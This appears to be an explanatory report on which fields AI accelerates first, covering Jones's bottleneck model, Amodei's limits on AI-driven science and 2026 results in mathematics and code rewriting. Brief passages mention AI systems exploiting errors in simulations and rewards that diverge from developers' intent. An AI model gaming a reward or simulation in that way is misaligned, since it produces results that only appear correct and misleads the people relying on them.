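# What AI speeds up first: early effects on science, technology and strategy before superintelligence

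## What is the question, and why would the order of AI's effects matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up some kinds of work far more than others. A system that drafts a thousand lines of software in a minute does not speed up a harvest, and it may only slightly speed up a drug trial in which doctors have to follow patients for years. The fields, technologies and people that gain speed first will help shape the world into which much stronger AI arrives. The order of AI's effects therefore matters, separately from the better-known question of when AI will surpass people altogether.

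Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, contrasted this question with a picture of the future that was common among people who worry about AI's long-run effects. In that picture, AI at first has modest uses, such as exciting demonstrations, digital assistants and better search. Shortly afterwards, with nothing of much consequence happening in between, AI can do any intellectual task far better than any person, and can transform the world or take it over.

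Karnofsky, who then helped lead the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought that things might go this way. But he also thought that AI in one narrow domain might "massively change the world and the strategic picture" well before any system had broad abilities. For example, armies and police forces might come to rely on AI-controlled robots. A coup would then depend less on whether thousands of soldiers went along with it and more on who controlled the machines. Or a company might build a system that only manipulates people, but does so extraordinarily well and at great scale. In biology, AI might fully solve the problem of how proteins interact, years before it could advance science as a whole.

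None of these systems would need to be good at much else. Karnofsky did not rank them or give them probabilities, and knew of nobody working on the question. It seemed hard to tackle alone, because it requires both people who know the newest AI systems and people who know the industries that might use them.

### A list of changes that might come first

Two years earlier, *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), had listed particular changes that might happen before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. People who reason about AGI tend to imagine it arriving in a world much like the present one. One remedy is to reason so abstractly that the details of the world don't matter. Kokotajlo's was to check one's reasoning against the listed changes.

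Kokotajlo compiled the list informally by brainstorming, asking other people, searching the web and reading existing lists, including Wikipedia's list of emerging technologies, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions and the projects of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Kokotajlo then narrowed the list by guessing which items were plausible and which would matter for AI safety or policy. That left 47 entries in six groups: inputs to AI such as computer chips, technical tools, human effectiveness, attitudes toward AGI, precursors to AGI, and shifts in the balance of power. Letters beside each entry mark what it might affect, such as how long advanced AI takes to build, how hard it is to make safe, or how easily governments and companies can coordinate.

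The first entry, narrow research tools, is close to this report's subject. Such tools might speed up technology in general or in particular fields, and several other entries on the list might then arrive with their help. Another entry covers persuasion tools, which a group in a conflict could use to recruit spies among its enemies, or a government could use to control its population. A third covers coordination tools, such as better voting systems or AI that arbitrates disputes. Kokotajlo noted that their effect depends on who has them. If only a few groups do, those groups might gain outsized influence, while wide use might reduce conflict generally.

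Kokotajlo openly acknowledged that the list was only a brainstorm, that it erred on the side of inclusion, and that no single entry got much study. Kokotajlo and Asya Bergal also made a button that draws a random future from whatever probabilities a reader enters. The default probabilities took a few seconds each to choose. Some of the resulting futures were so wild that Kokotajlo decided the probabilities were systematically too high.

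The button also treats every entry as independent of the others, which leaves out most of what makes their order interesting. Good research tools, for example, would make many other entries more likely. To let early events change the odds of later ones, Kokotajlo suggested giving each entry a probability for the next five years only, drawing, revising the remaining probabilities in light of what happened, and drawing again.

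Some entries have since come about. Kokotajlo imagined AI that understands human language well, and software that completes code the way a phone completes a text message. Large language models, which learn by predicting the next word, now do both. Powerful theorem provers now exist too. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, a group of researchers who study general intelligence in machines, reports that OpenAI's released model GPT-6 Astra then put the proof into a form that a computer can check, and verified it. The rush of money that Kokotajlo thought possible also came. George Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the idea of AGI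 has steered trillions of dollars in investment.

However, nobody has built a nanofactory or formed a world government. A list that errs on the side of inclusion was bound to get some items right, so the correct ones are weak evidence of foresight. Still, the correct items all needed software, chips and money, and little else from the physical world.

The "weak AGI" entry is harder to score because whether anyone has built it depends on what counts as AGI. Kokotajlo meant a system that can learn and do all the tasks people do, but less well than a skilled person.

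### What the main terms mean

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes that an AGI must have the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", meaning both breadth and depth of ability. To measure this, an AI system takes batteries of tests that psychologists use on people, and its results are converted into a score from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 percent is AGI.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued to Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On this view, AGI arrived when models acquired language, so Kokotajlo's weak AGI has existed for years. Joscha Bach, a longtime AGI researcher, disagrees. He argues that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading, whereas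 today's models need vast amounts of text and computing power.

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also thought it had. The AGI Society pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. Both men were responding to GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks at a computer's command line. The two tests don't share a scale, so we shouldn't read much into the gap between the scores. But a profile of what a model can do in different areas is more useful for working out what AI will change first than a decision about whether the model counts as AGI.

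*Transformative AI* is the more useful term for that purpose, because it refers to effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a greater one. A longer definition gives three ways to qualify:

- AI could do everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then drives such a transition.
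- AI could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of a human worker.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition itself.

The first and third do not require AGI. A system might qualify by outperforming people in a few domains, even if it does very badly in others. So transformative AI could come before AGI, and it is unclear which domains would make it transformative.

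*Superintelligence* means AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good made the basic argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, which could design better ones still. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops that could cause this. AI could improve AI software, which requires no new factories, or it could improve chip technology or chip production.

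The *strategic situation* is who has power at a given time, what tools they have, what they know and what they can agree on. It can change a great deal without any AI system becoming general. For example, a government with robot police is in a different strategic situation from one without them, even if the robots can do little besides police work.

### Three measures of speed-up

A speed-up is the factor by which a field's rate of progress rises. The number is meaningless unless it is clear what is being counted, and people who discuss AI and science often count different things.

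Some measures of AI's speedup count work done, such as lines of code, experiments run or papers drafted. For example, Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that GPT-6 Astra did nothing Goertzel could not have done alone, but did it faster. A stricter measure counts only verified results, which a proof, test, measurement or trial has shown to be right. An even stricter measure counts technology in use, meaning what people have built, bought, installed or prescribed.

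An example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a laboratory develops rust-proof coatings for steel bridges. Its chemists devise 100 formulas a year and test each one in a salt-water tank that can handle 120 samples a year. Two in a hundred pass. The road authority approves a coating only after a four-year trial on a real bridge. It can run four trials at a time, so it approves an average of one coating a year.

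Now the laboratory gets a capable AI system that devises 1,000 formulas a year. The tank is no bigger, so the AI picks the 120 most promising formulas to test. Because it picks well, 5% of them pass, or six a year. The AI also takes over the paperwork for the bridge trials, which cuts each one from 48 months to 44. It can't shorten them further because steel rusts no faster than before.

| What one counts, per year | Without AI | With AI | Speed-up |
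|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas devised | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| Coatings that pass the tank test | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Coatings approved for bridges | 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 times |

The laboratory now works ten times as fast, but a driver crossing the bridges would notice no difference because the trials are a *bottleneck*, a step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. The results of formal models of research speed depend largely on how much such steps limit the overall pace.

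The last row slightly understates the gain because it counts approvals and doesn't measure any improvement in quality. With six candidates a year to choose from instead of two, the authority can put better coatings into its trials.

With the AI, the backlog of tested coatings awaiting a trial also grows faster, by nearly five a year instead of about one. If the authority later opened more trial sites, or found a quicker trial that it trusted, use could jump without any further research. A small number in the last row therefore reflects present limits and is a poor guide to what happens when somebody removes them. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) allows for real delays in adoption but adds that uptake can still be swift, and feel sudden, once a technology is good enough.

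### Why the order matters

The order of AI's effects matters because earlier changes shape the power, tools and knowledge people have when later ones arrive. Two of Kokotajlo's entries, one on espionage and one on defence against it, illustrate this. If AI that finds software flaws advances faster than AI that protects against them, spies can steal from whichever AI project is ahead, and no project keeps its lead for long. If protection comes first, a leading project can stay ahead, so it matters much more who leads. Both tools may eventually exist, but the contest over the most powerful AI could be settled before the second one arrives. Forethought makes the general case by imagining three paths, ranging from an intelligence explosion in an otherwise familiar world to a path where AI first changes how people find information and make decisions. It finds that sensible preparations differ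 between the paths. This argument is weaker if the two-step picture is right, because no other change would have time to spread before superintelligence arrived. Forethought doubts that picture, arguing that technology rarely advances in large jumps and that the AI of late 2025 already seemed close to the kinds that could power important changes. The doubt seems reasonable, though it relies on a pattern among past technologies, none of which could help design its own successor.

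## What decides how much AI speeds up a field?

In the coatings example, AI let the laboratory devise formulas ten times as fast, but the road authority approved only 9% more coatings. That result depended on the AI's skill at chemistry, how much of the whole job it did, and how far the remaining steps held everything back. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones (2025) built a model from these three features that can describe any field of research. He asks how much faster a team, company or institute can make progress on a fixed budget as its AI improves, whether the goal is as narrow as finding one protein's shape or as broad as lengthening lives.

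### Two kinds of average

Suppose a chemist spends one day making a sample and one day measuring it, and then a new instrument makes the measuring nine times as fast. Each sample now takes a day to make and a ninth of a day to measure. That is about 1.11 days instead of two, so the overall speed-up is 1.8. The ordinary, or *arithmetic*, mean of the two steps' speed-ups, 1 and 9, is much higher, at 5.

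That is the *harmonic mean* of 1 and 9, which is one divided by the average of 1/1 and 1/9. Computer engineers use the same arithmetic, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much a faster part speeds up a whole machine.

Even if measuring took no time at all, the chemist would still need a day per sample, so the speed-up could never exceed 2. This limit is the harmonic mean of the speed-ups for the two steps, 1 for the chemist's work and infinity for the measuring. Jones (2026) makes the same point in the talk *AI in Research & Development*: a bottleneck limits the overall speed-up even when other steps become infinitely fast.

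One formula covers both averages and many others. It raises each number to the power θ (theta), averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/θ. A lower θ gives the slow steps more weight.

| θ | Average of 1 and 9 | If the 9 grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 5 | No ceiling |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 3 | No ceiling |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 1.8 | 2 |
| Minus infinity (the smaller number) | 1 | 1 |

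AI test scores are usually arithmetic means, because each right answer adds the same amount. But many research projects can fail because of one missing part, just as a rocket with no engine can't fly however good its other parts are. Jones points out that a system that scores 98% on a mathematics test may be a very good test-taker, but in a project the other 2% can ruin everything.

### The model and its limits

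Jones treats research as a large set of tasks, and the rate of progress as the θ-average of how much of each task the team completes. Three quantities then decide what AI does to a field:

- *The share of tasks that machines do.* Machines here include telescopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A task counts only if a machine does it at least as cheaply as a person would, so a dazzling but expensive system may not raise the share at all.
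- *How good the machines are at those tasks.* Jones combines their productivities into one average, which itself depends on θ, so weak machines drag it down.
- *The strength of the bottlenecks*, which is θ. Jones assumes that it is below zero.

The team splits its budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress it can. About two thirds of research spending goes to people, according to American and international statistics.

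If machines get 1% better at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by about a third of 1%, because machines account for about a third of the team's budget. The effect shrinks as machines improve further, because the team spends a smaller share of its budget on them.

If θ is −1 and machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, while people keep all of theirs, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast. This comes from two gains of 1.5 times, multiplied together. If we picture the tasks as steps done one after another, a team that spends its money well will give each task the same share of the time as of the budget. The machines' tasks took a third of the time and now take none, so the work goes 1.5 times as fast. The team can also spend the machines' third of the budget on the people's tasks, which makes the work 1.5 times as fast again.

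Even 2.25 is a generous estimate, because much of the spending on things other than people goes to buildings, materials and instruments, and AI may do little for these. If AI improves only half of the machine tasks, the rest of the work still takes five sixths of the original time and money. The two gains are then 1.2 each, and progress becomes 1.44 times as fast.

AI can also take over tasks from people. Let ρ (rho) be the fraction of their present tasks that people keep, and s the share of the budget that machines take at the start. If AI becomes infinitely good at everything else, the rate of progress multiplies by

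ρ(1 − s), raised to the power −1/b, where b = θ/(θ − 1).

When θ is −1, b is one half and the power is −2. Suppose people keep a tenth of their tasks and s is one third. The tasks they keep used to take up a fifteenth of both the time and the money, so progress becomes 15 × 15 = 225 times as fast.

The middle column below shows this limit for several values of ρ. The right-hand column shows the result of the same algebra for the less generous case, where half of the present machine tasks stay as they are.

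| Share of present human tasks that people keep | All machine tasks improve without limit | Only half of the present machine tasks improve |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.25 times | 1.44 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 2.25 times |
| 60% | 6.25 times | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 225 times | 18 times |
| None | No ceiling | 36 times |

The gap between 225 and 18 matters more than the 225 itself. Once AI does most of the thinking, the bottleneck becomes the microscopes, electricity and floor space, so removing the last people doesn't help much. The large numbers in the middle column therefore apply only to fields that need very little equipment beyond computers.

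In both columns, the share of tasks AI takes over matters more than how well it does them. Jones counts AI as transformative if it produces a tenfold speed-up, since the industrial revolution raised growth rates roughly ten to twenty times. With θ at −1, AI can't reach tenfold at any level of skill until it takes over about half of the human tasks. If people keep 40% of their tasks, the machines have to become about 100 times as productive to reach it, compared with about 10 times if people keep 20%.

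Automating more tasks is also disappointing if the machines don't get better at them. If machines that do half of all research tasks today took over the other half without getting better on average, progress would speed up 2.25 times. And if machines barely beat people on cost to begin with, full automation gains nothing, because the team swaps one expense for another of the same size.

On a log scale, half of each gain in the middle column comes from moving money to the remaining tasks. Jones assumes that the team can do this at fixed wages because research is a small part of the economy, around 3%. But if the remaining work needs field biologists or surgeons, and nobody can train more of them for years, extra money can't buy more of their work. The 225 then falls to 15, and the 4 to 2. Jones accepted in the 2026 talk that pay shifts toward work that stays hard to do. This benefits the people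 who do that work, but makes each extra hour of it more expensive.

### How much can we trust θ = −1?

The value −1 comes from a study of human research teams. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones examined how teams' results varied with their members, separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field, which means that a brilliant member does not make up for a weak one.

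Jones notes that the study varied people, not machines, and argues that the same principles apply to AI. The method of estimation does carry over, but I see no reason to expect the same number. How well one chemist's talent makes up for another's weakness is little evidence of how well a million easily generated hypotheses would make up for a shortage of laboratory benches.

The uncertainty about θ matters most where AI takes over nearly all the tasks. If people keep a tenth of their tasks, the ceiling is 3,375 times for θ = −1/2, 225 times for θ = −1 and 58 times for θ = −2. If they keep three quarters, the ceilings are 8, 4 and 2.8 times. So the model narrows the range fairly well for fields where people will keep most of the work, but hardly at all for the others.

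Jones also argues from history. Statistical software does in seconds calculations that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, and telescopes and microscopes improve on the eye almost without limit. Yet economics does not seem to have sped up tenfold since the software arrived, though Jones grants that this is hard to measure. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, solved an important step in drug design, but many slow steps remain.

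These cases are good evidence that θ is below zero, but poor evidence that it is −1. Suppose a tool perfects a task that took 5% of a field's budget. It can add at most 11% to the field's progress if θ is −1, and 36% if θ is −0.2, and nobody measures the progress of economics well enough to tell those apart. The argument is stronger for tasks that take up a large share of the work, as data analysis does in economics.

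*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to measure the bottleneck in AI research directly, by estimating how well thinking can replace computing power. In its baseline model the two replace each other easily, which corresponds to θ above zero and no ceiling. An alternative model accounts for the growing computing power that experiments on the largest systems need. In that model thinking can hardly replace computing power, which corresponds to θ far below −1. Both models are defensible and the data are limited, so the plausible values of θ span the whole range.

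If a simulation can predict how a material will behave, AI can do a task that once needed a furnace and a technician. That lowers ρ and leaves θ unchanged, but it can raise the ceiling a great deal. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) recommends using simulations as filters to reduce the number of real tests, but warns against using them as replacements. Simulations are often crude approximations, and an AI system that searches hard for a good result may find one that exploits an error in the simulation. The cost of real tests can also change independently of simulation. Sequencing a human genome has become several orders of magnitude cheaper, while developing a drug has become more expensive.

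Jones's model takes ρ as an input, so it cannot show how ρ changes as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks by a fixed percentage for every 1% improvement in AI technology. This matters in Jones's formula because each halving of ρ quadruples the ceiling when θ is −1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds indirect evidence that an intelligence explosion could still happen while some tasks resist automation, provided that AI takes over the others fast enough. A table of ceilings may therefore go out of date quickly in a field where better AI could do the remaining tasks, and slowly where those tasks involve waiting for cells to grow.

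The direct remedy is to measure the three quantities in each field. Jones's example is PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. The work is divided into 8,316 tasks that graders can mark separately, and the best system at the time completed 21% of it. To measure θ as well, experimenters could vary how much of each task a team completes and see how the final result changes.

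### First gains and lasting gains

All the speed-ups above apply just after AI improves. The later effect depends on whether discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find, which Jones represents with a separate number, φ (phi).

Suppose a chip's performance is 100 and research adds 10 points a year, whatever level the chip has reached. Performance is growing by 10% a year at first. AI then makes the research four times as productive, so performance rises by 40 points a year, which is initially 40%. After seven and a half years the chip reaches 400 and the growth rate is back to 10%, even though research still adds four times as many points a year as it did before AI.

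In this example φ is 0. When φ is below 0, even the number of points added each year falls as the easy ideas run out. When φ is above 0, each advance helps with the next, and the yearly addition keeps growing. When progress is measured as a percentage growth rate, the first gain fades whenever φ is below 1, and Jones cites evidence that this is the case for computer chips. A single jump in AI would then speed up such a field only temporarily. To keep the higher growth rate, the field would need continued improvements in AI or more money.

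### What keeps a task slow

The formula needs a value for ρ, and to estimate one we have to know which tasks will resist AI and why. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), offers a list. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter still helps when other things are in short supply. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei names five things that could run short or get in the way:

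- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- *Data.* Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- *Constraints from people.* Laws, habits and governments slow things down, sometimes for good reason. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
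- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

A shortage of data helps explain why AI may speed up some sciences much less than neighbouring ones. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, contrast biology, which is rich in data, with physics, where observations that contradict current theory are rare. They also expect gains to differ within a project, with AI tools better at designing things than at finding good questions.

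Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back at first, but he thinks AI will increasingly find ways around them, and that only the physical laws are permanent. For example, AI might invent a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment, or help build a bigger particle accelerator. Jones calculates that if most human research tasks can't be done on a computer, Amodei's millions of geniuses would not produce a tenfold speed-up. Both accept that bottlenecks exist, but they disagree about how long a given task will remain one, which can't be determined from a formula with a fixed ρ.

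*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a limit set by people's decisions rather than by laboratories. In the model, a project consists of many small decisions. AI handles the routine ones, but a person has to say what is wanted in the novel ones, check the output and correct mistakes. Better AI reduces the human time needed for each unit of the project, but total human time still grows in proportion to the project's size until AI can do the whole project alone.

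Liang says that this proportionality follows almost directly from the assumptions, and lists ways they could fail. Automatic checks, such as computer verification of a proof, remove most of the inspection. A system that learns during a project could need less and less instruction. One short instruction might also settle thousands of later decisions, which Liang expects to weaken the result but not overturn it. This seems to weaken the result more in mathematics, where a conjecture is a very short instruction for a very long proof, and OpenAI's models have proved many conjectures with little human steering. Liang's account fits product design or strategy better, because people there often discover what they want by looking at drafts.

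### Four things that stay scarce

In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory assumes that AI is better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work that can be done through a computer, and argues that selection, physical access, validation and institutional choice would then limit science.

An imaginary search for a material that can survive an extreme environment shows where each applies. Teams of AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut these to 40. In the selection step, the programme picks six to make. Physical access is scarce, so only two of the six fit into the instrument's schedule. Validation then requires someone to connect the measurements to calibration records and each sample's history before anyone can call a material a success. Finally, a project leader may have to choose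 between the candidate that would teach the most and the one that an urgent mission needs. This is an institutional choice that no calculation can settle, and someone has to be accountable for it.

DeBardeleben argues that AI will still face a limit in selection and validation wherever a task needs something that reasoning cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made or authority that has to come from an institution. This is a reply to an objection DeBardeleben raises, that both involve a lot of reasoning, so an AI that makes reasoning easy should make them easy too.

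The reply works well for physical access and institutional choice, but less well for selection, which is scarce mainly because tests are. If the programme could make and measure all 40 materials, it would not matter much which six it ranked highest. Better selection also produces more successes from a fixed number of tests, as when the coatings laboratory's AI raised the share of formulas that passed from 2% to 5%. So AI could relieve this scarcity considerably, although it isn't yet reliable at selection. DeBardeleben cites an experiment on ranking scientific hypotheses in which the better of two automatic methods was far from dependable.

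A long list of promising candidates can also share a mistake. If all 40 materials look good because of the same wrong assumption in the simulation, ranking them more carefully won't reveal it. DeBardeleben therefore wants laboratories to reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of the programme. Checking the results with several AI models is a weaker safeguard, because models trained on the same data may make the same error.

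Validation falls somewhere in between. With AI, it should take less effort to trace a claim back to its evidence, repeat the analysis and look for gaps. But when the evidence is too thin, the project needs another measurement and has to wait for the instrument again. Fields where a computer can do the decisive check don't have this wait. The same four scarcities therefore slow mathematics much less than materials science, even if the AI is equally good at both.

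### From a faster field to an early effect

Research in a field can speed up enormously without changing the world early. Forethought suggests five factors for predicting which of AI's large effects will come first, and only some of them involve the speed of research.

One factor is the technical requirements of a change, or what people still have to invent before it can happen. Another is the time to transformation, or how long people then take to refine the technology, install it and get used to it. Suppose a new kind of power plant needs 20 more years of research at today's pace, then ten years of construction. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the plants arrive in 12 years. A program that helps officials plan budgets needs only one more year of research at today's pace, then a year to spread. If AI makes that research 1.5 times as fast, the program arrives in 20 months, much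 sooner than the plants despite the smaller speedup.

Attention and investment also matter. Companies and armies are already pursuing some technologies, while others have no obvious buyer or face public opposition. Jones's figures give progress per dollar, not total spending, so a field with a high ceiling in the table may still move slowly because few people pay for work in it.

Forethought also recommends comparing technologies, because if one exists, we may be able to infer that another probably does already. For example, AI that can run a whole research project would very likely come after AI that can write the project's software. Such comparisons can show which of two effects comes first even when nobody can date either.

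The last factor is deliberate effort. Technologists and funders can direct money and talent toward a technology they expect to be useful later, and public debate can change the demand for it. A field that AI speeds up only modestly might then have an early effect because people prioritized it.

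## Why did mathematics and software speed up first?

In mathematics and software, a computer can hold the problem and the proposed answers, and can also run the decisive check. A proof or a program is text, so a computer can test it as soon as it is written, whereas a chemist has to put a new coating in a tank to find out whether it works. In the terms of Jones's model, AI can take over all but a few tasks, and there is little laboratory equipment to slow down the tasks it takes over.

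In the degree–diameter problem, the goal is to find the largest possible network given a limit on the number of links at each point and on the number of steps needed to get from any point to any other. Suppose the limits are three links and two steps. One step from a given point leads to at most three others, and each of those leads to at most two more, so the network can have at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 points. A network with ten points does exist. For larger numbers of links and steps, most of the answers are unknown, and people compete to find the biggest network.

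An AI system can work on the puzzle in a loop. It writes a program that builds a network larger than the current record. A second program counts the links at each point and the steps between every pair. If two points are too far apart, the second program identifies them, and the AI system changes the construction and tries again. The check is exact, and no round requires a person or an instrument.

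DeBardeleben describes the public table of records, which covers 126 combinations of links and steps. Between 1 January and 7 October 2026, contributors replaced records 192 times across 80 of these combinations, many of them more than once. The burst coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted systems. But the table's older history is incomplete, and DeBardeleben cautions that the timing doesn't show that AI caused the rise.

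The cause is clearer where a single system produced the result. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model changes code and a program scores each change. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method needs 49 and had not been improved on for 56 years.

### What Lean does

A computer can check every pair of points in a network, but most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so for those it has to check the proof instead. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

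Suppose somebody asks an AI system to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. The system first states the theorem in Lean, defining an odd number as 2k + 1 for some whole number k and an even number as twice a whole number. It then proposes a proof that writes the two numbers as 2k + 1 and 2m + 1 and their sum as 2(k + m). Lean rejects that line because it omits the two ones, and displays the equation it couldn't verify. The system changes the line to 2(k + m + 1), and Lean accepts the proof. Research proofs are far longer, but the loop is the same. An author can leave a gap only by marking it with the word "sorry", which anyone can search for.

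This check used to need an expert. When OpenAI tried ten research problems from the First Proof challenge in February 2026, it noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In a later batch, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an early version of the company's Astra model found the arguments, using computation that would have cost a customer about $2,000 for all ten. People then wrote the papers with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a step known as formalization.

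Automatic checks also make the models better. Developers train a model by rewarding it for some measurable result, which often differs from what they want. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of a cow detector that is trained on pictures of cows in grassy fields and may rely on the grass and miss a cow on sand. Mathematics is an exception where this gap can disappear, because a correct proof earns the reward and is also what the developer wanted. Software has only part of this advantage. A program can pass every test and still fail its users, because tests check only some cases while a proof covers all of them.

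### What AI has proved

*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026) reported that mathematicians were using AI to get results in a day that would once have taken weeks or months, though none was a great breakthrough. In May 2026, an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Within weeks, people had substantially improved on the model's result, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

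The pace then rose sharply. OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that the company announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September. By 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it sorted into 372 families of related results. DeBardeleben reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems. If each family settles one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product anyone can subscribe to. The same success rate would be very poor for a person who spent a year on each problem. *OpenAI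 just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The Navier–Stokes effort was far larger and used as many as 10,000 agents.

Three of the most famous theorems that AI proved in late 2026 concern computation and prime numbers:

- *The Unique Games Conjecture.* Some problems ask for a way to satisfy many constraints at once. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains the conjecture, roughly, as the statement that one such problem can be extremely hard even for someone who would settle for a poor approximation. OpenAI's October release includes the proof.
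- *The Riemann hypothesis.* The number of primes below any given number stays very close to a known formula, with an error of roughly the square root of that number. Anthropic proved a more general version in November.
- *VP ≠ VNP.* For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have similar sums with many more terms. The theorem is that the work of computing the permanent, using additions and multiplications, grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, whereas the determinant has a short method. Anthropic proved this on 23 November, and OpenAI released a proof later the same day.

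Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, covers the last two in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The VP ≠ VNP proofs also leave work to do. They show that computing the permanent of an n-by-n matrix takes more than polynomially many steps, but the best known method takes about 2 to the power n, far more than either company's lower bound.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas, spent many years trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, while the average result in the release took about three hours. The difference is huge, but it doesn't measure how much mathematics as a whole has sped up, because the model had generations of human work to build on and the 372 families leave out the problems it failed to solve. Results also vary greatly in importance, which is why mathematicians have sorted the open problems described in Epoch AI's *About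 FrontierMath* into tiers of significance. A count of manuscripts can't replace that judgement, although a list that includes these theorems clearly isn't just filler.

### Rewriting large programs

The most striking software examples of 2026 are rewrites. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the move took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. That is nearly 50,000 lines a day, too many for one person to read carefully.

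GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). One engineer did most of the work with a team's support. The engineer estimated that the AI bill was $120,000 and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. By that estimate, the rebuild was about three to seven times as fast in calendar time, and the saving in working time was probably larger.

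AI is unusually well suited to rewriting existing programs. The old program already defines what the new one should do, so engineers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. Rewriting in Rust adds another check, because its compiler, the program that turns code into something a machine can run, rejects many common memory errors. And whoever wrote the first version already made most of the decisions that Liang expects people to keep making.

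The two rewrites are good evidence about translating and rebuilding software but much weaker evidence about inventing it, because a new product has no old version to compare it with.

### Where the bottleneck went

Once a model can produce hundreds of results in weeks, the work that follows becomes the slow part. OpenAI formalized many of its October proofs, but not all of them, and promised to add more. DeBardeleben concludes that the bottleneck is now formalizing, independently reviewing and correcting results, and incorporating them into the mathematical record.

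A person still has to check the statement of a formalized theorem and its definitions. Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist, explains in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that the main concern is somebody coding the theorem incorrectly, rather than bugs in Lean. If the definition of "prime" accidentally included the number 1, Lean could correctly verify a theorem about the wrong set of numbers. Checking the statement and definitions is a much smaller job than checking a proof. If they are right, Aaronson notes, Lean establishes correctness well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

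Some mathematicians are also automating the review. Lean Pool is a public collection of 129 formalization projects with 900,009 lines of Lean. It uses automatic checks and the judgement of language models, instead of the demanding human review used for the main Lean library, so that it can grow faster.

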